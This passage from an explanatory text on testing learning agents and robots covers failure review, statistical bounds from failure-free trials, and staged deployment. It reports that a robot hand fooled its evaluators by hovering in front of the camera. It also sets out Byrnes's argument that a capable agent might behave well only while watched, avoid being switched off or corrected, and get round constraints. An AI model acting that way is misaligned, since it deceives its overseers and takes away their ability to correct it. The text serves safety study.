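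The designer should watch a random sample of episodes, along with the lowest-scoring ones, which may show accidents, and the highest-scoring ones, which may show loopholes. Video is not always enough. In the BIRD study, the raters' judgements of completion correlated well with the benchmark scores for simple tasks such as opening a drawer (0.78), but poorly for assisting a patient (0.36). The raters often could not see whether the robot's tool was touching the patient, and gave higher ratings than the measurements justified. The designer should therefore review recordings of forces and speeds alongside the video.

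An AI model that judged the same kind of clips could not replace the human raters. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the raters. It also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, but people noticed the problem, and the researchers rendered the clips again.

### What a clean test proves

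Suppose a trained policy completes 300 test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

A test of 300 episodes with no failures rules out failure rates above about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a fleet that completes 1,000 episodes a day would have ten failures a day.

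The bound applies to the tested policy, not to the weights that produced it. If the designer trains ten policies with the same weights and none turns out badly, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the share of bad training runs. A designer who plans to retrain regularly should test every new policy.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of episodes has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing the 300-episode test. If a designer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent, so a policy chosen because it passed needs a fresh test.

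Most importantly, the bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. If all 300 episodes had four robots and familiar partners, the bound does not cover eight robots or partners from another company. A larger network also needs its own test, because behaviour can change abruptly as networks grow.

### When failures are hidden or too costly

The main objection to relying on trial and error is that it works only if designers can see a failure and recover from it. Even a simple agent's failures can be hard to see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was being trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look to the evaluators as if it were holding the object. Recovery is a separate problem, because a force of 3 kilonewtons that does no damage in a simulation could badly injure a real patient.

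Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, develops the objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He is responding to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, that a reward could combine measured quantities to suit a user's request. If the user asked to get fitter, for example, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would then correct the combination over time.

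Byrnes calls this kind of correction "the usual agent debugging loop". Designers train an agent and watch it, and if it does the wrong thing, they switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. He thinks this works well today and will keep working for some time. But an agent good enough at planning would foresee that its designers might switch it off or change it. If it wanted something they didn't, it would plan to avoid this, for instance by behaving well while they were watching. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes adds that a penalty for lying or stealing looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught, so training could teach an agent to hide its failures.

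Byrnes accepts some trial and error, because even a good reward function may have parameters whose best values are very hard to predict without it. He compares these parameters to human drives, which vary in strength from person to person and cause serious psychological problems at either extreme. He would not know how to find the right strength without data. However, he expects any test environment to differ from the real world, so an AI that had learned to care about other AIs in testing might still be indifferent to people. Tuning also helps only if at least one setting gives good behaviour, and Byrnes believes nobody has yet found a reward function with such a setting for very capable agents. The cars that drove around the stop line had the same problem on a small scale, since no weight on the existing red-light penalty would have closed the loophole.

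His argument is a forecast about agents that plan far better than the robots and game players in the experiments above, and no experiment has tested it directly. A warehouse robot that sees only nine cells cannot deceive its designer, but its failures can still do damage. Designers have three main ways to reduce that risk.

The first is simulation, where a crash does no damage and software can record every force. But agents can exploit errors in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A policy can also do well in one simulator and badly in another, as the Tartu cars did.

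Staged deployment exposes the policy to real conditions gradually. An operator could start with two slow robots and a supervisor who can stop them, and add more robots only after 300 shifts without an accident. Each stage changes the conditions, so the count of accident-free shifts has to start again. The kind of agent Byrnes describes might behave well in the early stages because people were supervising it.

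Constraints, by contrast, block a harmful action whatever the weights are. A mechanical limit on a robot arm's force would protect the patient even if the reward favoured pressing harder. But the designer has to think of the harm in advance, and a very capable agent might find a way around the limit.
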